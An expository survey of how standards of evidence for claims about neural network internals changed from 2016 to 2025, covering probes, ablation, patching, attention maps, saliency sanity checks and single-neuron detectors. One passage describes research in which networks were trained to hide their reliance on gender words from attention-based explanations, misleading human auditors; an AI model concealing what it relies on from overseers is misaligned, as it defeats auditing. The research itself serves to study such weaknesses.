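# How standards of evidence for claims about neural network internals changed from 2016 to 2025

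## What a claim about a network's internals says, and what can support it

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from its weights, numbers that a training procedure adjusts until the outputs are good enough. Nobody writes down the rules by which it turns an input into an output, so interpretability research tries to recover them afterwards. Much of the research literature makes claims about parts of a network, such as that a neuron detects sentiment, a layer stores facts, or an attention head copies names. Such claims can mean several quite different things. The evidence that researchers expected for them changed considerably between 2016 and 2025, mostly because evidence for one meaning repeatedly turned out to be poor evidence for another.

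### The parts of a network

The smallest part of a network that researchers usually name is the neuron, or unit. A neuron holds one number, called its activation. The network computes it by taking a weighted sum of earlier numbers and then applying a simple non-linear step, such as replacing negative values with zero. Once training ends, the weights in that sum are fixed, and only the activations change from input to input. A layer is a set of neurons that the network computes together. Its activations form a vector, which the next layer takes as input.

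Most language models built since about 2018 are Transformers, a design from 2017. A Transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), keeps one vector per token, and updates these vectors layer by layer until it can assign a probability to each possible next token. Part of each layer processes each token's vector separately. The rest consists of attention heads, which move information between the vectors. Each head has attention weights, which determine how much information it takes from each vector. Although they are called weights, they are activations, which the network computes afresh for every text.

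In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) survey the parts of a network that researchers have singled out, including neurons, attention heads, whole layers and directions, which are weighted combinations of many neurons. Any of these can be the component in a claim that "component C does X". Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) observe in *Mechanistic?* that interventions make a network open to rigorous study in a way that a brain is not. An experimenter can record every activation, overwrite any of them mid-computation and run the same input again, so the difficulty is in interpreting the results.

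### Four readings of "C does X"

Chat models decline some requests, and a researcher might report that a certain layer "does" refusal. The weakest version of this claim is that refusal is decodable from the layer, meaning that a separate classifier, called a probe, can use the layer's activations to predict whether the model will refuse. To test this, the researcher records activations on many labelled prompts, trains the probe on some of them and measures its accuracy on the rest. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses this example and concludes from high accuracy only that refusal is decodable there. High accuracy doesn't show that the layer computes refusal, because an earlier layer may encode some other concept that affects both the activations and the refusal.

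A good score may not reflect anything the network learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found regions of a dead fish's brain that predicted social emotions. The paper describes a similar experiment on BERT, a language model, in which random weights replaced the trained ones and the network processed 300 sentences from film reviews. A probe still predicted with nontrivial accuracy whether a sentence was positive or negative, presumably because an untrained network's activations still carry information about the words. Researchers therefore need a control baseline, which is the same analysis run where the claimed mechanism cannot exist. For probes, a comparison with random weights removes some false discoveries and shrinks many of the remaining effects.

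"C does X" can also mean that C is necessary for the behaviour X. Researchers test this by ablation, which removes the component's contribution by setting its activations to zero or to their average over a dataset, and then measure what changes. If ablation damages refusal, the experimenter still has to measure other behaviours, because a component can matter for fluent text in general, as *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out, and ablating it will then hurt refusal along with everything else.

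Or C may be sufficient for X, meaning that it produces the behaviour when the rest of the network is disabled or held fixed. *Retrieval and competition* (2026), a study of a model of protein sequences, tested this by setting all but a few chosen components to zero and checking whether the behaviour remained. Activation patching is more common, and replaces C's activation on one input with its value on another. If a layer's activation from a harmful prompt makes the model refuse a harmless one, then intervening on that layer changes refusal under the conditions tested. Joshi and colleagues note that this does not make the layer *the* refusal mechanism.

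The most ambitious reading is that C computes X by a stated algorithm. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, describe the goal as a complete specification of the computation, potentially as explicit as pseudocode. Passing the weaker tests does not establish this, as a case from Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, illustrates. When Qwen2.5-7B added and subtracted clock times, ablating five selected attention heads cut the probability of the right answer by a factor of about 6.5, compared with at most 1.6 on other kinds of prompt. A probe could read task information from the heads, and restoring the leading head's own activation at the prompt positions repaired 82% of the ablation damage.

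This head seems to supply general context more than an instruction to add. If it selected the operation, moving its activation from an addition prompt into a matching subtraction prompt should push the model towards the sum. Doing so raised the log-probability of the sum by 1.209, but moving in an activation from a prompt that asked for the same computation as the target raised it by 1.338. Quirke ran the full version of this test on about eight of fifteen combinations of model and task and found no head that passed, though some untested component might.

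Papers often leave the intended reading of a claim unstated. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, audited ten interpretability papers and judged that eight, wholly or in part, used a validation score in place of the assumptions that a causal claim needs. The sample was small and hand-picked, so the result doesn't show how common this practice is.

### A network with three hidden units

One reading can be true and another false even in a network small enough to check by hand. In one such network, the input is two bits, *a* and *b*, and the hidden units are *h*₁ = *a*, *h*₂ = *a* and *h*₃ = *b*. The output is 1 when *h*₁ + *h*₂ ≥ 1 and 0 otherwise, so it always equals *a*.

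| Unit | What a probe can read | *a* = 1, unit set to zero | *a* = 0, unit patched from an input with *a* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *h*₁ | *a* | output stays 1 | output flips to 1 |
| *h*₂ | *a* | output stays 1 | output flips to 1 |
| *h*₃ | *b* | output stays 1 | output stays 0 |
| *h*₁ and *h*₂ together | *a* | output flips to 0 | output flips to 1 |

Probing, ablation and patching all give correct measurements of this network, but the results suggest different things about its units. A probe recovers *b* from *h*₃ perfectly, although the output does not depend on *h*₃. In a dataset where *a* and *b* usually agree, a probe on *h*₃ would also predict the output fairly well. Ablating the units one at a time suggests that none of them matters, because *h*₁ and *h*₂ each compensate when the other is removed. Patching suggests that *h*₁ and *h*₂ each control the output.

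The result of an ablation also depends on the value that replaces each unit's activation. If half the inputs have *a* = 1, *h*₁ and *h*₂ each average 0.5. Setting both units to that average makes their sum 1, so the network outputs 1 for every input and fails when *a* = 0. Setting both to zero makes it fail when *a* = 1 instead.

Raising the threshold from 1 to 2 leaves the output equal to *a* on every input but reverses the results of both tests. Zeroing *h*₁ alone now flips the output when *a* = 1, and patching *h*₁ alone does nothing when *a* = 0. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, analyse the same pair of cases as an OR gate and an AND gate, and warn that necessity and sufficiency do not generally imply one another. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves for an idealised model that, with enough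 redundancy, patching one component can flip a decision that no single ablation flips, and that without further assumptions neither effect bounds the other.

Trained networks contain such redundancy. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, which take over when ablation disables the heads that normally do a job. In one study the backups compensated for about 70% of the lost effect, so ablation understated the original component's effect but did not hide it completely. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025), Chen, Yang and colleagues sorted the connections inside the language model GPT-2 small by the kind of logic gate they formed. Removing one connection into an OR gate barely changed the output, and the connections into an OR gate almost always came from components with the same function.

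A circuit is the set of components and connections responsible for a behaviour. In the toy network, *h*₁ alone reproduces the output on every input, and so does *h*₂ alone, so a search for the smallest circuit that works will keep one and drop the other. Chen and colleagues found that in such cases the choice depends on arbitrary details such as the search order. The resulting explanation is not identifiable, meaning that the evidence does not rule out a substantively different one.

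### Plausible and faithful explanations

All these tests check whether an account fits the network, not whether readers find it convincing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insisted on separate terms, calling an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process.

Their argument uses an invented system that explains its decisions by highlighting words. The system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon do better with the highlights than without them, because sensible-looking highlights accompany correct answers. Yet every highlight misrepresents what the model relied on, so improved user performance cannot establish that an explanation is faithful. Users' opinions of the explanation cannot establish this either,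 because people who could judge whether it matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

Testing faithfulness directly is harder than defining it. Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests rested on unstated assumptions. One was that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. They reported this assumption without endorsing it, and the toy network is a reason to be cautious about it. The versions with threshold 1 and threshold 2 agree on every input but respond differently to every single-unit test that matters, so whether they use the same reasoning process depends on how much of a network's internals counts as reasoning.

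They also doubted that any explanation would be faithful without exception. An explanation is simpler than the model, so it loses information and must go wrong on some inputs, and a critic can always find a counterexample. They proposed asking how faithful an explanation is for particular tasks and inputs. That seems right, though it doesn't settle how much unfaithfulness is too much.

### The position around 2016

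Few of these distinctions were in general use in 2016, when Lipton complained in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that "interpretability" had no agreed meaning. Researchers called their models interpretable without defining the term, and he thought such claims had a "quasi-scientific character". He found at least two kinds of meaning. Some researchers meant transparency, either because a person could follow the whole calculation, because each part had an intuitive meaning, or because the training procedure came with guarantees. Others meant explanations produced after the fact, such as a sentence of justification or a picture of the pixels that mattered.

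The idea that each part has an intuitive meaning is the closest to "C does X", but Lipton advised against accepting it blindly. He noted that even in a simple linear model, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes age and immune deficiency. He was more wary of explanations given after the fact, because a system trained to imitate human justifications may produce plausible ones that do not describe its decisions. He recommended fixing a definition, stating an objective, and showing evidence that the explanation meets it.

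Surveys of explainable AI, a wider field than the study of internals, suggest that authors seldom did so. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier count of 190 studies from 1990 to 2017, of which only 21% contained any evaluation beyond toy examples. In its own sample of 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced a method, 33% offered only anecdotal examples and 58% reported some quantitative test. One of the properties these tests measured most often was coherence, or plausibility, which is how well an explanation agrees with what people already believe. User studies were rarer. They appeared in 22% of the sample, and *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) put the share at 0.7% across the whole literature.

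The tools available at the time encouraged this. According to Mueller and colleagues, networks had grown too large for the older methods of extracting rules from them, and researchers in the first half of the 2010s turned to visualisations and saliency maps, which were fast and worked at scale but only showed correlations. The current wave of work in which researchers switch neurons on and off began around 2017 and spread after 2020, when Vig and colleagues published a way to score the causal importance of neurons and attention heads.

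## Attention weights and saliency maps as explanations

Around 2016, the usual evidence for how a language network reached a decision was a heat map of the input text, with darker shading on the words that supposedly mattered most. In a saliency map, the shading comes from gradients, which measure how quickly the network's score for a class changes when each input number changes slightly. In an attention map, it comes from the attention weights that the network itself computes. Readers judged both kinds of map by eye, and if the darker words seemed sensible, they took the map as evidence that the network relied on those words.

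### Maps that looked right

Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, drew saliency maps for three recurrent networks, which read a sentence word by word and carry a running summary forward. For "I hate the movie", the word "hate" stood out in all three maps. For "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", the simplest network's map emphasised only the second clause. Yet that network rated the whole sentence very negative and the second clause on its own positive, so it must have used words that the map did not emphasise. Li and colleagues reported this as a limitation of saliency maps.

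Researchers could often find a reason for an unexpected map too. In *Interpreting Neural Networks to Improve Politeness Comprehension* (2016), the map of a polite request on Wikipedia put much more weight on "help" than on "please" or "could you". The paper explains that such requests presumably amount to asking for help. That may be right, but a map that put more weight on "please" or "could you" would have been even easier to explain.

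Standards of evidence for accuracy and interpretability could differ sharply within one paper. In *RETAIN*, Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016) built an attention model that predicted heart failure from medical records, using 3,884 patients who developed it and 28,903 who did not. To measure accuracy, they set aside 15% of the patients, compared the model with five others and estimated the uncertainty of every score. To evaluate interpretability, they chose one patient. Old skin complaints contributed little to the prediction, "as expected", while recent heart problems contributed a lot. Reversing the order of the patient's visits lowered the predicted risk from about 25% to 9%, and separately adding two heart medicines to the record lowered it to 22%. These responses were sensible, but they don't test whether the displayed contributions were correct.

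The model's design does more to address faithfulness. Attention usually weights the outputs of a recurrent network, each of which already mixes information from several visits. RETAIN uses recurrent networks only to compute the attention weights, which it applies to a linear encoding of each visit. Its score is therefore a sum with one term for each diagnosis, drug or procedure. These terms are exact contributions to the score if the attention weights stay fixed, but in practice changing a diagnosis also changes the weights.

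Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) had already used a more direct test in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*. They deleted words, or set input dimensions and hidden units to zero, and measured the change in the network's log-probability for the correct answer. Redundancy complicated the results. With one popular set of word vectors, a single dimension out of 50 dominated almost every task. When they removed it and retrained the network, another dimension took over, and when they removed both and retrained, accuracy did not fall.

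Critics of attention maps later quoted the same paper's claim that attention "provides an important way to explain the workings of neural models". They left out the qualification that this holds at least for tasks such as translation, where output words line up with input words. They tested attention mainly on classification, but other papers, including *RETAIN*, had made the claim for classification.

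### Different weights, same prediction

Those critics were Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*. The networks they studied represent each word *t* by a vector *h*ₜ, give it an attention weight *α*ₜ, and pass the weighted average to a classifier:

*h* = Σₜ *α*ₜ*h*ₜ, where the weights are non-negative and sum to 1.

In most of Jain and Wallace's experiments, the vectors came from a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions, so *h*ₜ can carry information about the whole text, not just word *t*. They reasoned that if attention weights faithfully explained a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and very different weights should produce a different prediction.

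"Attention is not Explanation" compared how attention weights, gradients and the effect of deleting each word ranked the words in a text. It used Kendall's *τ*, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. On IMDB film reviews, a BiLSTM's attention weights had an average correlation of 0.37 with gradients and about 0.30 with the effect of deleting each word. With a simple averaging encoder, which represents each word without using its context, the correlation with gradients was about 0.65. Across all the datasets, which also included news articles, hospital records and question answering, the BiLSTM's average correlation with gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47.

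To test the second expectation, they kept the vectors *h*ₜ fixed and shuffled the attention weights among the words 100 times for each text. The median change in the output was often small, even for texts in which one word had held most of the weight. For each text, they then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by at most 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets of weights and about 0.69 for sets that don't overlap. For many texts, the divergence came close to that maximum. In one negative review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the alternative weights emphasised "was", but the network's output was 0.01 with both.

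The formula shows how this can happen. If the encoder made every *h*ₜ the same vector, the weighted average would equal that vector whatever the weights were. A BiLSTM doesn't make the vectors identical, but it can spread the information in "waste" over the vectors of neighbouring words, which makes a heat map over the original words misleading. For hospital records of patients with diabetes, however, shifting the weights did change the prediction, probably because a few telltale words contained the evidence.

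Jain and Wallace acknowledged that gradients are not a ground truth and that a long text has many irrelevant words whose arbitrary order lowers *τ*. They argued that this noise should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and deletion, which was generally much better. They also conceded that a trained network might never produce the alternative weights by itself.

### An explanation or the explanation

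This last point became central to Wiegreffe and Pinter's (2019) reply, *Attention is not not Explanation*. They found the correlation results convincing but objected to the search for alternative weights. Training adjusts the attention mechanism together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace had instead searched for weights separately for each text, so they had not shown that any trained network would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that people offer attention as one possible explanation, not the only one. An IMDB review has 179 tokens on average, and the classifier reduces their weighted vectors to a single number, so it is unsurprising that many sets of weights produce the same number.

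The objection is strong against treating the alternative weights as equally good accounts of what the network did, but weaker when the claim being tested is causal. Suppose the claim is that the network classified the review as negative because it gave "waste" a high attention weight. If moving that weight to other words leaves the output unchanged, that is evidence against the claim, even if the network would never have moved the weight itself. The strength of this evidence depends on how far one trusts an intervention that puts a network into a state it does not normally reach, a problem that also affects ablation.

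Wiegreffe and Pinter also ran experiments on six of the datasets. They first trained networks whose attention weights were fixed to be equal. On AG News, a set of news articles, these networks had an F1 score (where 1 is perfect) of 0.960, compared with 0.964 for networks with ordinary attention. Attention contributed so little there that shuffling it could hardly affect the results, and they dropped both news datasets, writing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". On the diabetes records the gap was larger, 0.706 compared with 0.775.

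To find out how much attention weights normally vary, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight networks from different random starting points. The weights were surprisingly stable for short film-review sentences (the SST dataset), but they varied considerably between networks for patients without diabetes. This makes the divergent weights that Jain and Wallace found for those patients less impressive.

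They then trained a network to imitate the original's predictions on every text while keeping its attention weights far from the original's. One such network matched the original on IMDB, with an F1 of 0.906, although its weights diverged from the original's by 0.405 on average. For a given divergence, the predictions degraded more than they had in the text-by-text search. Jain and Wallace had therefore overstated how much the weights could change without affecting the predictions, but their basic finding held.

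One test transferred the weights to a simpler classifier that processes each word in isolation. If the weights mark words that matter for the task, they should help this classifier. The table gives the classifier's F1 scores.

| Attention weights given to the simple classifier | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
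| Taken from the ordinary BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from the network trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On all four datasets, the BiLSTM's weights beat those the simple classifier learned. The weights of the network trained to differ did much worse than the BiLSTM's, except on the anemia records, where the two tied. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute the tie to the many positive cases with a few telltale words, and to that network's weights staying closer to the BiLSTM's than they did on the other datasets.

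This shows that ordinary attention weights contain information about which words are useful for the task, but not that the BiLSTM relied on those words, because a word such as "waste" is useful to almost any classifier of film reviews. A probe's accuracy would not show that reliance either.

Jain and Wallace had shown that attention weights over a BiLSTM do not necessarily identify the words behind a prediction, and that different attention maps can yield the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter agreed that this should concern anyone seeking a single faithful explanation, and they defended attention mainly as a source of plausible explanations. Much of the dispute was therefore about the meaning of "explanation", an ambiguity that Jacovi and Goldberg tried to remove a year later.

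### Erased and hidden weights

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) used a less demanding standard. They asked only whether attention weights correctly ranked the vectors entering the attention layer by importance, ignoring how those vectors related to the original words. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1 and checked whether the classification changed.

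Removing the largest weight usually had more effect than removing a random one. But in networks that attended to whole sentences, usually ten or fewer per document, 84% to 90% of decisions, depending on the dataset, didn't change after either removal. Serrano and Smith then removed weights in order of attention or gradient until the decision changed. In every network with an encoder that mixed information between words, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did. Without such an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better, which supports the view that mixing was a large part of why attention ranked inputs poorly.

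An auditor has a more practical worry, which Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, turned into an experiment. They trained networks to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies, in data where gender helped to predict the answer. During training they added a penalty for attention to words such as "she" and "Mr":

penalty = −*λ* log(1 − total attention on the listed words).

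With a penalty of strength *λ* = 0.1 on attention to gender words, a BiLSTM's attention to them fell from 50.3% to 0.08%, while its accuracy stayed at 96.4%. A network that never saw gender words reached only 93.3%, so the penalised one was evidently still using them. Three graduate students who looked at attention maps said gender had influenced 66% of the predictions with ordinary maps and none with manipulated maps. They rated the manipulated maps nearly as trustworthy as the ordinary ones, at 2.67 out of 4 against 3.00.

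Pruthi and colleagues found two ways the networks got round the penalty. In a related task, identifying gender from pronouns, they set the attention on all pronouns to zero after training. The BiLSTM still got more than 99% of cases right, because other words' vectors carried the information. The accuracy of a network that didn't mix information between words fell to about 50%. During training, its vectors for pronouns had grown longer, which offset their small weights. The second way points to a general weakness of attention maps. The network multiplies each weight by a vector, so a small weight on a long vector can contribute as much as a large weight on a short one.

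### From looking at heads to removing them

Meanwhile, Transformers were replacing recurrent networks, so researchers had dozens or hundreds of attention maps to interpret instead of one. The smaller version of BERT, for example, has 144 attention heads. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) tested which of these heads followed grammatical relations. For each head, they paired every word with the other word it attended to most, then compared these pairs with the sentence's grammatical annotations.

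One head linked direct objects to their verbs with 86.8% accuracy, compared with 40.0% for the best rule that always picks a word at a fixed distance. Such comparisons were essential for interpreting the scores, because the best head for nouns that modify other nouns scored 70.4%, while always picking the next word scored 70.2%. No single head did well at grammar overall.

Clark and colleagues also found that more than half of all attention in layers 6 to 10 went to the marker that BERT places between and after texts. Yet gradients indicated that changing these large weights would barely affect the output. The head for direct objects mostly attended to the marker when the current word was not a noun, and the researchers suggested that heads attend there when their function doesn't apply to the current word. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) describes a related effect in a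 theoretical model. Because a head's weights must sum to 1, a head that isn't attending to the relevant token has to put its weight on irrelevant ones, which makes the attention map noisy. Variants of the formula that relax this constraint give less noisy maps.

Where a head attends does not show whether the network needs it. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) examined both attention patterns and the effect of removing heads in a translation model. They first identified heads that attended to a neighbouring word, to a grammatically related word or to the rarest words in the sentence. Then they multiplied each head's output by a gate and continued training with a penalty on the number of open gates. On one English–Russian dataset, removing 38 of the 48 heads that process the source sentence lowered BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with reference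 translations, by 0.15 points. The heads with recognisable roles were the last to be removed.

Pruning heads gives better evidence than a map does, but the network kept training while heads were removed. Voita and colleagues saw some roles "drift", as heads that had tracked neighbouring words began to track grammar as well. The surviving heads therefore show what is enough for a smaller network, which may not be quite what the original relied on.

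Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, avoided this by switching heads off without further training. In a larger English–French model, they removed, one at a time, the 96 heads that process the source sentence. Only eight removals changed the BLEU score significantly, and four of those improved it. In BERT, reducing any one layer to its best head did not significantly lower accuracy on a test of logical inference between sentences. But when the translation model's last layer of output-to-source attention kept only one head, the score fell by more than 13 BLEU points.

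Heads that can be removed one at a time with little effect cannot all be removed together, as with *h*₁ and *h*₂ in the three-unit network above, so a model still needs many of them. When Michel and colleagues removed heads from across the whole network, starting with those that seemed least important, performance held up until about 20% were gone from the translation model and 40% from BERT, and then dropped sharply.

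These studies also measured overall accuracy, which is coarser than a claim about a particular head. Even if removing BERT's direct-object head left overall accuracy unchanged, the head might still matter for the few sentences that depend on a direct object. Later work on circuits linked heads to narrower behaviours by intervening on them in a single task.

The 2019 findings have held up fairly well. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) still starts from the findings that heads specialise and that many can be removed with little loss. It adds that recent work using causal methods has found that a head's effect depends on context, so a single score per head may not describe it. In the theoretical model of *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, a network with *H* heads and *F* hidden features to track can lose about *H* − *F* heads, leaving roughly one per feature.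 This would explain why many heads can be pruned even though heads specialise, but it can't be checked against a trained language model because *F* is unknown there.

### Saliency maps of networks with random weights

Research on images had run into a similar problem a year earlier. Saliency maps for image classifiers often traced the outline of a bird or a dog convincingly, and researchers judged new methods partly by how sharp the outline was. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a control that needed no human judgement about what the map should look like. If a map explains what a network has learned, it should change when the experimenter destroys that learning.

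"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" began with a trained classifier and replaced the weights of its final layer with random numbers, then those of the layer before it, and so on down to the input. At each stage, the paper recomputed the saliency map for the same image and measured its similarity to the original. A variant randomised one layer at a time and left the others intact. A separate test used networks trained on shuffled labels. Such a network can memorise its training images but cannot learn any real relation between images and labels, so its maps should differ from those of a normally trained network.

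Plain gradients passed the test, as did Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to weight the activations of a late layer and produces a coarse map. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. The first discards negative values as it traces the gradient back to the image, and the second combines the first with Grad-CAM. Their maps hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the higher layers, although the network could no longer classify anything. Some other methods gave mixed results. For instance, maps that multiply a gradient by the input kept showing the object's shape because the input itself supplied it. The researchers compared the methods that failed to an edge detector, which produces a recognisable outline without a trained network.

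In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) analysed Guided Backpropagation mathematically. They concluded that it partly reconstructs the input image, regardless of which class the map is supposed to explain.

Later critics accepted the idea of the control more readily than the conclusions about particular methods. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of images confounded the result. If the object is the only conspicuous thing in an image, a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to it, so accurate maps of the two would look alike. Yona and Greenfeld designed simple tasks to avoid this problem, and some of the original conclusions did not hold on them.

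In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) pointed out that randomising the top of a network leaves the lower layers unchanged. Channels that are strongly active in those layers are still likely to influence the output strongly, so even a faithful map should change only to a limited degree. They also showed that uninformative, noisy maps score very well, because one noisy pattern doesn't resemble another. The test can therefore expose a map that ignores the weights, but passing it is weak evidence of faithfulness, and ranking methods by their scores is a mistake. Dissatisfaction with saliency maps was also one reason some researchers began to call their own work "mechanistic".

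### What attribution methods cannot tell in general

These experiments left open whether a better method would solve the problem. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that a large family of methods has limits that no refinement within the family can remove. A feature attribution method gives each input feature a number for its share in the output. Many users prefer complete methods, whose shares add up to the difference between the output for this input and the output for a baseline, such as a black image. The theorems concern methods that are complete and also linear, which means that the attribution for a sum of two models is the sum of their attributions. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, two of the most popular methods, have both properties.

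The difficulty appears even in models with a single input, such as *f*(*x*) = *x* and *g*(*x*) = 3*x* − 2*x*². Both functions equal 0 at the baseline, *x* = 0, and 1 at the input to explain, *x* = 1, so completeness forces the attribution to be 1 in both cases. But a small increase in *x* from 1 raises *f* and lowers *g*, whose slope there is −1, so the attribution does not show which way to move *x* to raise the output.

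With many inputs, completeness fixes only the sum of the attributions, so the proof also needs linearity to reach a similar conclusion about individual features. If the class of possible models is moderately rich, as it is for neural networks, no rule based on these attributions is guaranteed to beat random guessing on questions such as whether the output would rise with a given feature. In the worst case, the rule's rates of correct "yes" answers and correct "no" answers add up to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves.

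This result is about guarantees, so attributions may still be informative for a particular trained network, as they are for a linear model. But users who rely on them need some reason to think the network is well behaved near the input, and completeness does not provide one, although it had seemed a mark of quality. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know about the model's behaviour, then running the model repeatedly on altered inputs to find out. In their experiments, this simple approach could outperform more elaborate attribution methods.

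## Single neurons as detectors of concepts

A claim that a neuron detects a concept is broader than a heat map of one input, because it should hold for every input the network might receive. The best-known such claim from the period was that a single neuron seemed to register whether a review was favourable.

### The sentiment neuron

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units only to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. They then ran labelled reviews through it and trained a linear classifier on the units' final activations to separate positive from negative reviews. The classifier could use every unit but relied heavily on one.

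On IMDB film reviews, this unit's activations formed two clear clusters, one for positive and one for negative reviews. A single threshold classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units together and 91.87% for a strong earlier system trained on labelled reviews. Radford and colleagues inferred from the small gap between one unit and all of them that this unit held almost all the network's information about sentiment. OpenAI's announcement, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), also described the unit as containing "almost all of the sentiment signal".

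The gap shows only that the other 4,095 units add little to what the sentiment unit provides. They might still duplicate its information, as *h*₂ duplicates *h*₁ in the three-unit network above.

Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) tested this in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations* by retraining the classifier without the sentiment unit. The table shows the classifier's accuracy on sentences from film reviews (SST and MR), customer reviews (CR) and full-length film reviews (IMDB).

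| Units available to the classifier | SST | MR | CR | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| The sentiment unit only | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

Removing the sentiment unit lowered performance by less than one percentage point on every dataset, and the remaining units performed better than the sentiment unit alone. Donnelly and Roegiest also drew 1,000 random sets of 100 units. On SST, most of these sets performed better than the sentiment unit.

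They found a second weakness in the classifier, which read the network's state only at the end of the text. Adding the word "Wonderful" to the end of every SST test sentence cut the full classifier's accuracy from 91.76% to 52.17%, close to chance. A classifier that used each unit's average over the whole text was hardly affected. On the long IMDB reviews, accuracy held up with one extra word but not with ten. The final activations therefore reflect the most recent sentiment more than the sentiment of the whole text.

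Radford and colleagues also fixed the sentiment unit at +1 or −1 while the network generated text, and the reviews became positive or negative accordingly. One sample with the unit at +1 begins "Best hammock ever!", and one with the unit at −1 includes "A waste of time and money." The negative samples sometimes contained positive sentences. Because this is an intervention on the network, it supports a causal claim that classification accuracy cannot. But the evidence was a short table of samples, with no count of how often the sentiment matched and no comparison with fixing other units that also predict sentiment.

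Donnelly and Roegiest refuted the claim that one unit holds nearly all the sentiment information. They removed the unit from the classifier's inputs but not from the language model, so they did not test whether it affects the generated text.

The unit was also not an accident of one training run. In a later version of the paper, *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2018), the best unit of a second network reached 92.42% on IMDB. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) interprets the original finding as a sign that the network represented sentiment linearly, as a direction in its activation space. Such a direction does not have to coincide with a single neuron.

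### Measuring what a neuron responds to

Radford and colleagues had labels for the concept they found, but for most neurons, researchers had no concept in mind beforehand. They ran the network on many inputs, sorted the inputs by the neuron's activation, and named whatever the top few had in common.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, turned this procedure into a measurement for image classifiers. They combined existing datasets into a collection of images with labels for nearly 1,200 concepts, including objects, parts, textures and colours. Most of the labels specify which pixels show the concept. A unit in these classifiers produces a map of activations, one for each region of the image. For every unit, Bau and colleagues chose a threshold that only 0.5% of its activations exceeded, enlarged the map to the size of the image and highlighted the areas above the threshold.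 They then compared these areas with each concept's labelled areas across the whole dataset:

IoU = (area both highlighted and labelled) / (area highlighted, labelled or both).

A unit counted as a detector of its best-matching concept if this score, the intersection over union, exceeded 0.04. This threshold is lenient, since highlighted and labelled areas of equal size need to overlap by only about 8% of each. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not how the networks ranked.

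They also asked people whether the labels described the image regions that activated each unit most. In the last convolutional layer of a network trained to recognise places, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%, partly because the dataset had few suitable names for simple visual patterns. A unit that responds consistently to a concept will still score badly if the dataset lacks that concept.

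The most informative experiment tested whether single neurons have any special status. Szegedy and colleagues had earlier found that random mixtures of units were as interpretable as the units themselves. Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 units of the last convolutional layer with 256 random mixtures of them, using a rotation that preserves all the information. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. In this network, then, concepts lined up with individual neurons far more often than with random mixtures.

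If the next layer reverses the rotation, the network makes exactly the same predictions as before, even though it has far fewer interpretable units. The rotation therefore does not show that the network needs its detectors to classify well.

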